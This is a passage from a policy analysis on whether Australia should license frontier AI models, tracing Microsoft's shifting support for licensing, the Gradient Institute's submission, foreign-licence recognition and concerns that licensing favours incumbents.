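The first two would help the regulator find out where a powerful model was running and who was using it. The third, a labelling rule meant to prevent deception, would apply to far more than frontier models.

The comparison with banking is limited because a bank has to see a payment to process it, while a cloud company can run a model without reading what its customers type. Looking for misuse could therefore mean reading confidential work. Smith left open who should collect and keep customers' data, and later acknowledged that the rules would have to be balanced against privacy and freedom of expression.

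### What the Department heard about licensing

It is not known whether Microsoft's submission discussed licensing. Microsoft could have asked Australia to license models itself, recognise other countries' licences, or wait for an international agreement.

The closest evidence is Smith's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, less than six weeks after the Australian consultation closed. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) argued that an AI system evaluated as safe in one country should be able to qualify as safe in another, just as common aviation standards let an aeroplane fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. For Australia, that would mean recognising foreign licences. But Smith was advising Congress, and Microsoft's Australian office may have asked for something milder. Brookes reported that Dennett supported a "sandbox", in which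 companies test a technology under supervision before the government settles the rules.

OpenAI raised licensing with the Department, but only for future generations of foundation models. It could presumably have kept selling GPT-4, which Smith had used as his example of a highly capable model, without a licence. HSF Kramer reported that OpenAI encouraged companies to adopt voluntary commitments while governments worked on regulation.

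The Gradient Institute gave the Department a detailed argument for regulating foundation models separately. McCalman and colleagues argued that a narrow AI system, such as one that reads number plates, can go wrong only at that job, so the law that covers the job is probably enough. But as a developer adds computing power to a foundation model, the model gains abilities that nobody designed. Tests can miss some of these abilities, and once the model is in wide use, somebody may find a prompt that brings out a dangerous one.

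Gradient concluded that regulation has to begin during development. Australia already requires the makers of medicines and genetically modified organisms to show that they are safe before release. Gradient wanted the same burden of proof for frontier models, under global safety standards that countries might enforce through licensing and liability. It thought Australia could lead this work, for example by sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations General Assembly.

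Gradient's argument also implies that a licence can guarantee little, because if tests can miss a dangerous ability, no developer can prove that its model has none. A regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every frontier model, while one that accepted the available tests would sometimes approve a dangerous one. Smith proposed limiting releases and continuing to monitor models afterwards. That is reasonable for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but it does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

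### An American model with Australian customers

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Iowa and sells access to it through Microsoft's cloud, and an Australian hospital wants to use it to summarise patient records. Running a model takes less specialised equipment than training one, so a data centre in Sydney or overseas could handle the hospital's requests. Under the Blueprint, an American regulator would already have licensed the model and the Iowa data centre.

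If Australia issued its own licences, it could refuse the model or inspect the data centre in Sydney. It would need experts who could evaluate the model, and the developer would have to give them access. The developer might decide that the Australian market was too small to justify a second application. An Australian licence would also do little about the risks of training, because training would be over before the developer applied.

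If Australia recognised an American licence, the hospital could use the model sooner and Australia would avoid repeating the tests. But Australia would be relying on another government's judgement, and the United States still had no such licence in mid-2026. If Australia waited for an international agreement, the hospital could use the model under existing health and privacy law, but no public body would necessarily have checked it for dangerous abilities.

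Recognition is the most practical choice for a country with no frontier developer, provided the country keeps its own power to suspend a model, but it cannot guarantee that a model stays available. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. A British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Fable 5 returned in early July, but an Australian licence would not have kept it available in the meantime to a hospital that depended on it.

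### Whether licences protect incumbents

The main objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that are already ahead. An established company can pay for lawyers and outside testers, and withstand months of delay, more easily than a new one can. Microsoft, which rents out data centres, would also have gained because every developer of a highly capable model would have had to use a licensed data centre or build one. It had offered to help governments set the threshold and requirements for a licence. Gradient supported regulation but warned that the rules must not help the leading laboratories cement their advantage.

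Supporters can reply that the scheme covers only a few very expensive models. A company that can afford a machine like the one in Iowa can also afford to apply for a licence, and a start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model would not need a model licence. Licensing would also constrain Microsoft, since a regulator could delay or refuse approval for a model the company wanted to sell.

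This is a good reply for the model licence, at least while the threshold stays high. It weakens as training gets cheaper, because a threshold based on abilities would then cover more developers, including smaller ones. Developers who publish their weights would have a particular problem, since they cannot control which cloud runs the model or who uses it. Smith told the Senate that Congress would need to think carefully about the effect on open-source models, but offered no solution.

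The reply is less convincing for the data-centre licence. Even if few companies train frontier models, many run applications on them, and all of those applications would have to run in licensed data centres. Smith expected developers to have several licensed providers to choose from. Brookes reported that Amazon Web Services already had about a third of the Australian cloud market and Microsoft about a quarter. Strict security standards, even justified ones, could make it harder for smaller providers to compete. A government could reduce this problem by writing the standards independently of the large providers and helping smaller ones to meet them.

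### How Microsoft's position changed

Microsoft kept arguing for licences through 2023. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* reported a speech Smith gave in London in June. He expected that a powerful model would have to pass a safety review before deployment, much as an aeroplane or a bus does, and thought it "probably should get a licence".

In September, Smith supported a framework from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. As *Certified Safe* (2024) describes, the framework would have made developers' licences depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The regulator could also have audited companies that applied for licences. Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step", though he wanted more discussion of the details.

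The following month, as the British government prepared for its AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) told it that the company supported a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for frontier models. Microsoft also described its joint safety board with OpenAI, which since 2021 had reviewed several frontier models before release, including GPT-4. The board could examine a model closely, but both companies on it stood to profit from the model's release.

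A year later, Microsoft took a very different position in *AI for startups*, a joint statement with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Nadella, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The two companies wanted governments to regulate AI only where the benefits of regulation outweighed its costs, to focus on how people apply and misuse the technology, and to avoid new barriers to starting a business. The statement does not mention licensing, but its principles are hard to reconcile with the Blueprint, since a licence applies to the model before anyone has used or misused it and is itself a barrier to entry. However, the statement was about policy for start-ups, and it was a compromise between two companies that acknowledged they might not agree on everything.

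By July 2026, Smith was again arguing that frontier models need to be assessed before release. He also told Nolan that the US government had been right to act on the risk it saw in Anthropic's model, but complained that it had only export controls to act with. He described American policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and wanted the government to have the tools it needed without being "heavy-handed". A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary review of new models and explicitly avoided formal licensing, and Smith did not call for a licence in its place.

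Microsoft's position therefore softened. It still wanted someone to assess the most capable models before release, but it had stopped publicly asking for a legal requirement that companies wait for approval. This matters because, under a voluntary review, a company that dislikes the result can release its model anyway, unless the government can use another law to stop it.

### What Australia has instead

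Australia does not license frontier models, and the role of its AI Safety Institute is to test and advise. If the institute found that a model gave dangerous medical instructions, for example, it could warn the health regulator, but the regulator could take enforcement action only if it had a law to apply.

The government also makes agreements with individual AI companies. It signed one with Microsoft on 23 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026). The Department describes such agreements as high-level and not legally binding, with improved safety among their aims. ChannelLife Australia reported that Microsoft's agreement is tied to the government's expectations of data-centre developers, which include supporting the energy transition, using water responsibly, and investing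 in skills and jobs. These expectations are reasonable, but quite different from the security standards and customer checks in the Blueprint.

The AI safety regulator that Albanese announced in November 2026 could bring Australia closer to Microsoft's 2023 scheme, because companies would have to allow independent assessment of their models. A licence would go further by making them wait for the regulator's approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a US bill that the news outlet Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If Congress passed it, Australia could choose to recognise American approvals.
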